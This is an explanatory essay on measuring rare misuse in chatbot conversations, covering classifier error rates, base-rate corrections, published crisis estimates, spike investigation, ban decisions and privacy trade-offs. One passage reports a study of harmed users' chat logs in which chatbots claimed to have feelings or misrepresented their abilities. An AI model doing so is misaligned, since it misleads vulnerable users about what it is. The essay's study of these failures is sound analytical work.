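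The other two effects need different checks. A fluent speaker can compare a sample of original conversations with their translations or summaries. To test the classifier, researchers can have people translate one set of conversations into several languages, then compare the flag rates. Because the content is the same in each language, a large gap would have to come from the classifier or the translations rather than from what users wanted.

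### Why most flags can be wrong

Even small error rates matter because the behaviour that safety staff look for is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a certain kind of abuse, and a classifier catches 95% of these (its sensitivity) but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it flags 95 of the 100 abusive ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its roughly 1,095 flags, or 8.7%, are correct.

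Now suppose that people who write in another language abuse the service just as often, but the classifier's false positive rate for that language is 0.3%. It again flags 95 cases of abuse, along with about 3,000 harmless conversations, or about 3,095 in all. The flag rate is 2.8 times as high, although the rate of abuse is the same.

A steady difference like this wouldn't cause a spike if the analyst compared each language with its own past, but it could cause one in a country where people use both. If the second language grew from 10% to 40% of the country's conversations, perhaps because a popular app had added it, the change in language alone would raise apparent abuse by 46%, from about 1,295 to 1,895 flags per million.

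False flags can also hide a real increase. If abuse in the first language rose sixfold, to 600 cases in a million conversations, the classifier would catch 570 of them and still flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Total flags would rise only 43%, from 1,095 to about 1,570, which would not trigger an alarm set for a doubling.

### Working back to the true rate

If the analyst knows both error rates, simple algebra can recover the true rate. Epidemiologists use this method, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

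true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The numerator removes the flags that would appear even if nobody abused the service. The denominator allows for the abuse the classifier misses. In the first language the flag rate was 0.1095%, so the formula gives (0.1095% − 0.1%) / (95% − 0.1%), or about 0.01%, which is the 1 in 10,000 we started with.

The numerator is a problem because it is a small difference between two much larger numbers. The table shows what happens if the flag rate stays at 0.1095%, the sensitivity at 95% and the true false positive rate at 0.1%, but the analyst assumes a slightly different false positive rate.

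| False positive rate the analyst assumes | Estimated abuse per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 6.3 |
| 0.09% | 2.1 |
| 0.10% | 1.0 |
| 0.11% | −0.05 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the false positive rate either doubles the estimate or gives an impossible negative number. Using the first language's false positive rate to correct the second language's figures would give 22 cases per 10,000 instead of one. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less. If the classifier caught 70% of abuse and the analyst assumed 95%, the estimate would be about a quarter too low.

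Measuring a false positive rate that precisely requires reading many conversations. Suppose staff check 10,000 harmless conversations and find that the classifier flagged ten. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, so the corrected estimate could be six times too high or below zero. To know the rate to within 0.01 percentage points, staff would have to check about 380,000 harmless conversations.

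Reading a random sample of the flags takes far less work. If 43 of 500 flags were correct, the share of correct flags overall would probably lie between 6% and 11%. Multiplying that range by the 1,095 flags gives between about 67 and 121 real cases per million, which is close enough to the actual 95 for most purposes. The analyst still needs an estimate of the classifier's sensitivity to work out how many cases it missed.

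### How well a model agrees with people

Researchers have measured some of these error rates on real conversations about distress. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The team excluded non-English logs, and all the logs it studied showed signs of delusional thinking. A Gemini 3 model checked the messages for 28 features, such as a user expressing violent thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings.

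To test it, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves without seeing the model's answers. The model agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of them. Given how often each side said yes, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 49%. The usual way to allow for this is Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.78 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.57

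A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human raters scored 0.61 among themselves on a related measure, so the model did nearly as well overall as another person might be expected to.

The average combines categories with very different levels of agreement. For messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities, the kappa between the model and humans was only 0.08. People also found this category hard, but the kappa between them was 0.45. An increase in the model's count for this category would be almost no evidence that chatbots were misrepresenting their abilities more often.

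Half of the 560 messages were ones the model had marked as matches. The other 280 were chosen at random, ten for each feature, and are a fairer guide to how the model would perform on ordinary messages from these logs. The model flagged 49 of these 280. People found 25 matches, 19 of which the model had flagged. So 39% of the model's flags were right, and it reported about twice as many matches as people found. These figures pool all 28 features, so they can't be used to correct the count for any single feature.

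The model did much better with suicidal thoughts. Two researchers read all 81 messages it flagged in this category and confirmed 69. If users wrote roughly half of all the messages, the 12 wrong flags imply a false positive rate below 0.01%, less than a tenth of the rate in our example. A model can therefore find a rare behaviour and be right most of the time. The team used a strict cutoff for this category, accepting only messages the model scored at least 9 out of 10. A strict cutoff also tends to miss more messages, and the researchers couldn't tell how many because they read only the flagged ones.

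The label for violent thoughts had a similar cutoff, but Moore and colleagues confirmed only 82 of its 133 flags. They had revised their instructions many times to help the model tell role-play from sincere statements. They list role-play and euphemisms for suicide among the difficulties, and recommend the tool only for broad statistics or as a first filter before people read the messages.

Sometimes a model applies a label fairly sensibly, but the label measures something other than what its name suggests. Hicke and Tomlinson had a model judge whether each conversation had completed the user's task. Two people making the same judgment agreed with each other on only 62% of a test sample, and the model agreed with them on 52% and 39%. The team deliberately included many unusual cases in the sample, and estimates agreement at 72% and 81% with cases in their normal proportions.

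When the researchers read WildChat conversations that the model had marked incomplete, they found that many contained no task, just a message like "Hi". They therefore treat the label as a sign of how concrete the request was. If a chatbot's new home page encouraged more people to say hello, the model would mark more conversations incomplete, and a reader who took the label literally would think the chatbot was failing.

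### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

The best-known published rates for a rare harm come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February but gave no new rates. If the October rates still held, about 630,000 and 1.35 million users would fall into the two groups each week. People can easily drop the words "possible" and "potential" when they repeat these numbers. The figures are not counts of diagnoses, and one person can appear in both groups.

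OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on estimates of such rare events, that its estimates may change materially, and that future figures may not be comparable. It also makes the base-rate argument, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the conversations that matter.

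Erring on the side of caution is sensible if the aim is to help. Showing a crisis line to someone writing a sad novel does little harm, while missing a person in danger may lead to a death. But a classifier that errs this way will overstate how common the danger is unless someone corrects the count. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't give its system's sensitivity or false positive rate, or say whether the published estimates already allow for false flags.

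If they are uncorrected flag rates, the true figures depend heavily on an error rate that outsiders don't know. The table applies the correction, assuming 80% sensitivity.

| Share of unaffected users wrongly flagged in a week | True rate for psychosis or mania | True rate for suicidal planning or intent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.075% | 0.175% |
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 0.125% |
| 0.07% | 0% | 0.10% |
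| 0.15% | Impossible | 0% |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, given how few false flags Moore's team found for suicidal thoughts. But their rate was per message, and OpenAI's estimates are per user. Someone who sends 50 messages a week gives a classifier 50 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one message in 100,000, and one flag were enough to count the user, about 0.05% of harmless users would be counted each week. If people began sending 100 messages a week, that share would double to about 0.1%, and the increase could be mistaken for a growing mental health crisis.

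OpenAI also published rates per message, which were 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.05% for suicidal thoughts. The per-message rate for suicidal thoughts includes implicit signs, but the per-user rate covers only explicit ones, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the number of such messages per person.

The true rates could also be higher than published, since people in distress don't always use words that a classifier recognises. The estimates are good evidence that ChatGPT needs to handle these conversations well, because even a third of 0.15% would be a very large number of people. But they would be a poor baseline for detecting change. If OpenAI reported 0.10% for psychosis next year, the increase from 0.07% could come from more illness, longer conversations or a better classifier.

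### When the measuring changes

Improving a classifier makes its new counts hard to compare with the old ones. Suppose a company replaces the classifier in our example with one that has the same sensitivity but half the false positive rate, 0.05%. Flags per million fall overnight from 1,095 to 595, even though the amount of abuse hasn't changed. A careless reader could conclude that a new safety policy had cut abuse by 46%.

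Companies often replace their models, and a new model may label the same conversations differently. Many of the measures in the Economic Index come from asking Claude questions about transcripts, as Anthropic explained in January, and Tamkin and colleagues planned from the start to move Clio to the latest Claude models. Rewording the question can also change the labels. Conversations with a crime novelist and a worried cat owner would both get a yes to "Is this conversation about poison?" but should get a no to "Is the user trying to poison someone?"

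Accuracy figures for one model don't automatically apply to another either. Hicke and Tomlinson labeled the purpose and subject of conversations with prompts that closely follow those of an earlier team, which had reported kappas of 0.57 and 0.70 against human labels. That team tested GPT-4, but Hicke and Tomlinson used the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index changed several things at once. Anthropic moved from one-week samples to daily ones, added the classifier for outputs, and published its data by month, with separate results for API traffic and for chat combined with Cowork, its product for longer office tasks. The classifier was new, so it had no older series to interrupt. Daily sampling is a clear improvement because a single week can be unusual. The February sample, for example, ran from the 5th to the 12th and coincided with the release of Claude Opus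 4.6, as Anthropic noted at the time.

Weekly and monthly figures aren't interchangeable. For example, a topic might stay level except for two days at eight times its usual share, roughly as tax did in April. A seven-day sample that included both days would put the topic at three times its usual share, while the average for a 30-day month would be about one and a half times. If someone plotted both kinds of figure on one line, interest could appear to halve or double because the window had changed.

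The remedy is to run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations. If the old one produces 1,095 flags per million and the new one 595, the drop on the chart comes from the change of classifier. Staff can then read a sample of the conversations on which the two disagree and may find, for instance, that the new model no longer flags résumés. This need not cost much. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

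A single conversion factor calculated from the overlap works only while the mix of real and false flags stays the same, so it fails during a spike in abuse, when the analyst most needs it. Here the new count is 54% of the old one, so new figures are converted to old ones by dividing by 0.54. If abuse rose sixfold, the new classifier would flag about 1,070 conversations per million, and the conversion would give about 1,970. The old classifier would have flagged about 1,570.

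If the company still has the old conversations, it can avoid this by relabelling them with the new classifier and keeping the original figures as well. If it has deleted the conversations, it can run both classifiers for several months before retiring the old one, and compare their results separately for each language and major topic.

A change in sampling is easier to correct afterwards. Anyone with Anthropic's new daily data can pick out seven days and calculate a figure the old way. Outside readers can't, because Anthropic publishes the data as monthly totals.

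## How much checking should come before action?

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI detected a ChatGPT account that seemed to break the company's rules, and the company banned the account after human review. OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that it had not alerted the police because it found no "credible and imminent planning" at the time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to the police, the user later killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

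Companies also make the opposite mistake. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that the Argentine financial firm Belo lost more than 60 Claude accounts without warning. Anthropic cited policy violations but didn't specify which, and later restored access. The OECD lists the case as an AI incident because the firm's staff lost access to important work and data (*Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, 2026).

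The Tumbler Ridge case concerned a single account, and nothing suggests that a spike led to Belo's suspension. But the same two errors are possible with spikes, and people disagree about which to worry about more. *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats*, a paper on disease tracking, supports both sides. It attributes late responses to real outbreaks largely to the time verification takes, but also says that false alarms can spread rumours and overwhelm the people who handle them.

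A false alarm about a country could harm people who have done nothing wrong. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that some people say Anthropic blocked them after they proved their identity with Russian documents. The cause may have been Anthropic's restrictions on where it offers Claude, not suspicion of misuse. If the complaints are accurate, they show how a rule about a country can affect people regardless of what they typed.

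Too many false alarms can also make staff ignore the next one. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data* describes a system that searched American emergency calls for signs of contaminated water. It raised 85 alarms, about five a month, and all of them were false. Health officials found even that rate too high, and the operators added another condition for raising an alarm.

### Sixty conversations about poison

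The company has sampled 5,000 conversations from our small country this week. At the usual rate of 0.2%, ten should be about poison, but the classifier has labelled 60 that way.

An analyst can first check whether chance explains the rise, since the calculation takes seconds. If the true average were ten, the probability of seeing 60 or more would be far below one in a trillion trillion, so something other than sampling luck must have produced most of the rise.

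The analyst then sorts the 60 conversations by their opening words and by account. Forty-four share one template and come from three accounts, which explains 88% of the 50-conversation excess. The three accounts aren't necessarily malicious, because someone could be using a program to write warnings for pesticide labels.

That leaves 16 conversations where the analyst expected ten, provided the ten doesn't include templated traffic from earlier weeks. Chance alone would produce 16 or more about one week in 20. If the company watches 1,000 combinations of topic and country with similar counts, about 50 will show an excess this large in a week when nothing unusual has happened.

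An authorised colleague reads the 16 conversations and finds four with the wrong label, including one from a fan of the band Poison and one about a toxic manager. Twelve remain. Their closeness to ten may be misleading, because the ten came from the same classifier and nobody has read those conversations. The table shows how much this affects the comparison.

| Share of an ordinary week's ten that is mislabelled | Real poison conversations expected | Chance of 12 or more |
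|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30% |
| A quarter | 7.5 | 8% |
| Half | 5 | 0.5% |

In the last row, the 12 would be a good reason to keep investigating. To find the right row, the colleague reads 40 conversations with the same label from four ordinary weeks. These are mixed in with the 16 and have no dates, so the colleague can't be stricter with one group than the other. Suppose ten of the 40, a quarter, are mislabelled. Because 40 is a small sample, the true share could plausibly be as high as 40%. Even then, 12 or more real conversations would turn up by chance about one week in 50, or in about 20 of the 1,000 combinations every week.

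The analyst therefore refers the three accounts to staff who are authorized to open them and makes no claim about the country's residents. Next week's sample will show whether the small remaining excess continues.

### Which check comes first

Each check takes time and has some chance of explaining the spike. If the checks are independent and the analyst stops at the first explanation, the expected time is shortest when the analyst starts with the checks that have the highest chance of explaining the spike per minute spent. The figures below are invented.

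| Check | Minutes | Chance that it explains the spike | Chance per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a change in the total, the classifier or the product | 5 | 20% | 4% |
| Compare openings and accounts | 15 | 40% | 2.7% |
| Read this week's conversations and older ones | 120 | 30% | 0.25% |

In this order, the average investigation takes about 75 minutes (5 + 0.8 × 15 + 0.48 × 120), because the second check is needed 80% of the time and the third 48% of the time. In the reverse order, it would take about 133 minutes.

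In practice, checks often explain only part of a spike, as the template did here, but doing them in this order still helps. Removing the 44 templated conversations first left 16 to read instead of 60. Reading conversations also intrudes on people's privacy, which is another reason to do it last.

New York City's health department follows a similar order when more people than usual arrive at hospital with vomiting or diarrhoea, as Balter, Weiss and colleagues describe in *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*. Staff first look at which hospitals account for the rise, or at a list of the patients' ages and complaints. They then call the emergency departments and compare other data, such as medicine sales. They review medical charts only for the more worrying signals, and they rarely collect specimens.

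A simple comparison with other data can be enough. *Investigating a Syndromic Surveillance Signal with Complimentary Data Systems* (2016) describes five signals that the city's system detected in sales of antidiarrhoeal medicine one June. Investigators compared them with other disease data and concluded that shops may have been running promotions. An AI company could similarly check whether it launched a feature or a free offer in the week of an anomaly.

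### When the evidence is enough

A simple rule from decision theory gives a way to decide when to stop checking. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is correct. It makes sense to act when:

p × harm avoided > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

This is the same as acting when p is greater than the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of that cost and the harm avoided. The probability needed therefore depends on the action. In the table below, one unit is roughly the cost of an hour of an analyst's time, and all the figures are invented.

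| Action | Harm avoided if the suspicion is right | Cost if it is wrong | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare openings and accounts | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Limit the accounts' requests for a few days | 15 | 5 | 25% |
| Ban the accounts | 20 | 60 | 75% |
| Publish a warning about the country | 10 | 200 | 95% |

Suppose one in five similar past spikes involved abuse, so p starts at 20%. Comparing the accounts is clearly worthwhile, because the expected benefit is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the expected cost is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A ban isn't, because it has the same expected benefit but an expected cost of 0.8 × 60 = 48. A public warning isn't either, with an expected benefit of 2 and an expected cost of 160.

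The shared template might raise the probability of abuse to 50%, which would justify limiting the accounts for a few days but not banning them. If authorised staff then found that all three accounts had paid with stolen cards, the probability might reach 95%. A ban would then have an expected benefit of 19 and an expected harm of 3.

The public warning depends on a different claim, that more of the country's residents are asking about poison, and the template made this less likely. Suppose that in a typical week ten of the 1,000 combinations contain a real rise of about this size, and another 50 show one by chance. The probability that the 16 conversations reflect a real rise would then be 10 in 60, or 17%. Finding the mislabelled conversations lowers it further, even though the same investigation can strengthen the case against the three accounts.

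The harms in the rule are arguably guesses, but the rule counts only harm that the action would prevent. If someone values the harm avoided at 100,000 units because a poisoning might kill, a ban needs a probability of only 0.06%, and the company would end up banning novelists who ask about poisons. That value is too high if a banned poisoner could still use a library or open another account. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account months before the attack, so a ban alone doesn't always prevent much harm, and nobody can know whether telling the police would have prevented more.

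The company can also usually act after another check. If that check takes two days, acting immediately avoids only the harm of those two days. At 2 units of harm a day, an immediate ban would be justified only if the suspicion were at least 94% likely to be right. At 500 units a day, the threshold would be about 6%, and waiting for certainty would be a mistake. A temporary limit on requests is often a good compromise because the company can undo it within minutes if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

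### How health agencies sort their alarms

Health agencies have handled far more alarms of this kind, and some have published what became of them. England's surveillance service is the largest example. Each day it checks more than 12,000 series of figures, from sources such as doctors' consultations and calls to a medical helpline, and produces about 100 alarms (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019, *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*).

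An analyst scores each alarm on how large the excess is, whether it has happened recently, whether it runs against the national trend, and whether several data sources show it. If the score is high enough, a consultant epidemiologist usually looks at the season, the location, and the patients' ages and severity of illness. Of 67,505 alarms between August 2013 and October 2015, fewer than 600 have scores from this second stage. Staff kept watching 380 and declared 62 to be alerts, which means they might matter for public health.

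Other systems vary widely. *Implementation and Initial Analysis of a Laboratory-Based Weekly Biosurveillance System* covers bacterial infections in southern France, and *A Syndrome-Based Surveillance System for Infectious Diseases Among Asylum Seekers* covers reception centres in Austria. In *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe how South Korea's disease agency searches news reports from around the world. The table also includes New York's 138 signals of local stomach illness clusters.

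| System | Alarms or signals | Judged important or linked to an outbreak | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, several sources | 67,505 | 62 | 0.09% |
| Southern France, laboratories | 5,915 | 14 | 0.24% |
| Austria, reception centres | 405 | 26 | 6.4% |
| South Korea, news reports | 2,844 | 425 | 15% |
| New York, local stomach illness | 138 | 0 | 0% |

The shares depend heavily on what each agency counts as an alarm. Korean staff had already picked the 2,844 signals from 99,945 items, and the share would be 0.4% if measured against all the items. An alert also isn't a confirmed outbreak. Lake and colleagues point out that their records contain staff decisions, which may have been wrong.

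A response also doesn't prove that an alarm was real. *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response* reports that local health agencies in Ontario took some action on 946 of 1,969 alerts about respiratory illness (48%). Agencies that had standardised supports for handling alerts acted on 41%, and the others on 55%. The records don't show which group was right. In 38% of the cases where staff wrote that no response was warranted, they also described responding.

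England can tolerate a system in which only about one alarm in 1,000 is useful because most alarms end after the brief first stage. If every alarm led to a public warning, the service would have issued about 1,000 unnecessary warnings for each useful one. AI companies could likewise give many spikes a quick look but very few a full investigation.

Lake and colleagues also tested software that predicts what the epidemiologists will decide, and one of their changes to it illustrates the decision rule. One version chose the most probable outcome. It found 21 of the 62 alerts and wrongly labelled 29 other alarms as alerts. A revised version declared an alert whenever the probability of one reached 20%, which makes sense if missing an alert is four times as bad as raising a false one. It found 27 alerts and wrongly labelled 49 other alarms. The revision therefore found six more alerts and raised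 20 more false ones, or about 3.3 for each extra alert found, which is worthwhile if a missed alert is as bad as four false ones.

Even the revised version missed more than half of the alerts, and the researchers want it to support human decisions rather than replace them. The epidemiologists seem to have used knowledge that nobody had entered in the database.

### The outbreaks that raised no alarm

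More checking can weed out false alarms, but it can't find an outbreak that didn't trigger an alarm. Between November 2001 and August 2004, New York investigated 49 outbreaks of stomach illness that it had learned of from sources other than its hospital monitoring system. The system detected none of them, mostly because few or no patients had gone to an emergency department.

In one school outbreak, 65 children went to a hospital that didn't supply data to the system. Balter and colleagues obtained the hospital's records, reran the analysis and found a local signal of six cases of diarrhoea where 0.2 were expected. Staff would probably not have investigated it, because 24 of the city's 138 earlier signals were larger. The system had also counted vomiting and diarrhoea separately, which split one outbreak into two weaker signals. An AI company can similarly miss a real rise when its software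 divides one topic between two clusters.

When Balter and colleagues simulated separate analyses for four age groups and three combinations of symptoms, the system produced 296 more signals a year. Staff who had too little information about a signal often waited to see whether it continued the next day. Balter and colleagues admit that waiting gives up the speed that was the reason for having the system.

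Getting a firm answer took much longer. After a citywide rise in February 2004, the department sent clinics 20 specimen kits. Ten children returned samples, and five of those were tested for viruses. Four contained norovirus, a common cause of vomiting. The results arrived on 24 March, more than five weeks after the rise.

When an illness is deadly enough, an agency can investigate almost every alert. *Evaluation of Early Warning, Alert and Response System for Ebola Virus Disease* reports that during the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, health teams began investigating 188,184 alerts, 96.6% of the total, within two hours. The median time for a team to arrive was 11 minutes. The teams' immediate response was to go and investigate. The equivalent for an AI company would be to have someone on call to examine any spike that might involve a biological weapon, even if students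 turned out to have caused nearly all of the spikes.

Early investigation can also gain useful time. The Korean agency spotted eight events an average of 20 days before the World Health Organization (WHO) posted them. Its staff also decided that five other events posted by WHO didn't count as events by Korean standards, so competent agencies can disagree about which of the same reports deserve attention.

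### A person before a ban

Anthropic's policy on clusters fits the decision rule. Tamkin and colleagues worry that automatic enforcement would affect innocent people who fall into a suspicious cluster, so the company takes no automatic action based only on Clio's clusters. In the cases the paper describes, a few designated staff reviewed the suspicious clusters in a secure environment before Anthropic removed any accounts.

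The promise about clusters doesn't cover the classifiers Anthropic also uses to detect and block harmful conversations. On a page updated in July, Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. A small team could not have investigated each account by hand, so automated systems must do much of this work.

The company's appeals figures give a rough idea of the errors. The table compares them with the figures Anthropic (2026) published for the previous six months.

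| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. The company may have become less accurate or more willing to admit mistakes. Overturned bans amounted to 0.4% of all bans in 2026, but that isn't the error rate, because someone who loses 5,000 fake accounts has little reason to appeal and an innocent user may switch to another chatbot instead.

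Human review also has limits. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that OpenAI has only a very small team to search through millions of ChatGPT messages, and that the team can't keep up with the disturbing ones. Tamkin and colleagues note that the work is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material. If staff have time to read 200 conversations a day, each false spike they investigate leaves less time for real ones.

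### Privacy against verification

In the poison investigation, nearly everything useful came from information that published figures leave out. The analyst needed the text to find the template, the account records to count the senders, and the conversations to find wrong labels.

Privacy thresholds could make the published data look even stranger. With minimums of 15 conversations and five accounts, outsiders would see poison questions jump from nothing to 60, or would see nothing if the three accounts were the only ones asking.

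Someone worried about privacy could fairly object to the decision rule too. If a company takes a closer look whenever the probability of abuse is above 5%, as many as 19 in 20 of those looks could be at people who have done nothing wrong. Questions about poison may also be very private, for example when the person asking fears a violent partner.

The objection is much stronger against reading conversations than against comparing them. Software can turn the first 500 characters of each conversation into a fingerprint, a short code that is identical for identical text. It can also replace account names with random numbers. An analyst could then learn that 44 conversations share an opening and come from three accounts without reading them or knowing who owns the accounts. That check explained 88% of the excess.

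Reading the other conversations should require stronger evidence. If the intrusion raises the harm of a false alarm from 1 unit to 10, and the harm avoided stays at 20, the probability needed to justify acting rises from 5% to 33%. By that standard, the analyst should probably not have asked a colleague to read the 16. The three accounts had already been referred and only a modest excess remained, so waiting for next week's sample was the less harmful choice. Reading them would make more sense if the company were about to publish a claim about the country.

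Anthropic partly resolves the conflict by restricting access. Staff who use Clio for research cannot see raw conversations, and only a few others can trace safety results to accounts. This protects users from casual curiosity, but outsiders, including the researchers in Anthropic's 2026 pilot, still have to trust those few people.

An independent auditor could examine the accounts under a duty of confidentiality and publish only a conclusion. The public could then rely on someone other than the company, but one more organisation would see private conversations.

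### What to publish with a spike

A company could give outsiders much of what they need without releasing a single conversation. For the rise in our small country, a short note would be enough:

- The sample contained 5,000 conversations. The classifier labelled 60 as being about poison, compared with a usual ten.
- Forty-four shared a template and came from fewer than five accounts.
- Reviewers found the wrong label on four of the other 16, and on ten of 40 from earlier weeks.
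- The company checked 1,000 combinations of topic and country that week and changed neither the classifier nor the sampling method.
- Staff are reviewing the accounts behind the template.

A reader could repeat the whole calculation from these lines and see that they contain no evidence about the country's residents. "Fewer than five accounts" is deliberately vague to make a business behind the template harder to identify. The company could also wait a month before publishing to avoid warning the account holders during the investigation. Abusers would still learn that shared templates attract attention, but Anthropic has already made that public.

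Without such details, even a serious number is hard to interpret. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline. More than 200 referrals in three months could mean that more users were planning violence than before, or that OpenAI was referring users to law enforcement more readily. To tell which, a reader would need the earlier totals, the number of accounts that staff reviewed, and any change in the standard for a referral.

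A company that publishes notes only on its successes would mislead readers about how reliable spikes are, so it should also report how many spikes it investigated and how each investigation ended. New York's health department had written records of only 20 of its 236 signal investigations. England's service recorded a decision for only 592 of its 67,505 alarms, but it had logged every alarm, so Lake and colleagues could treat the blanks as "no action". An AI company with a similar log could replace the decision rule's guess of 20% with a figure from its own records.
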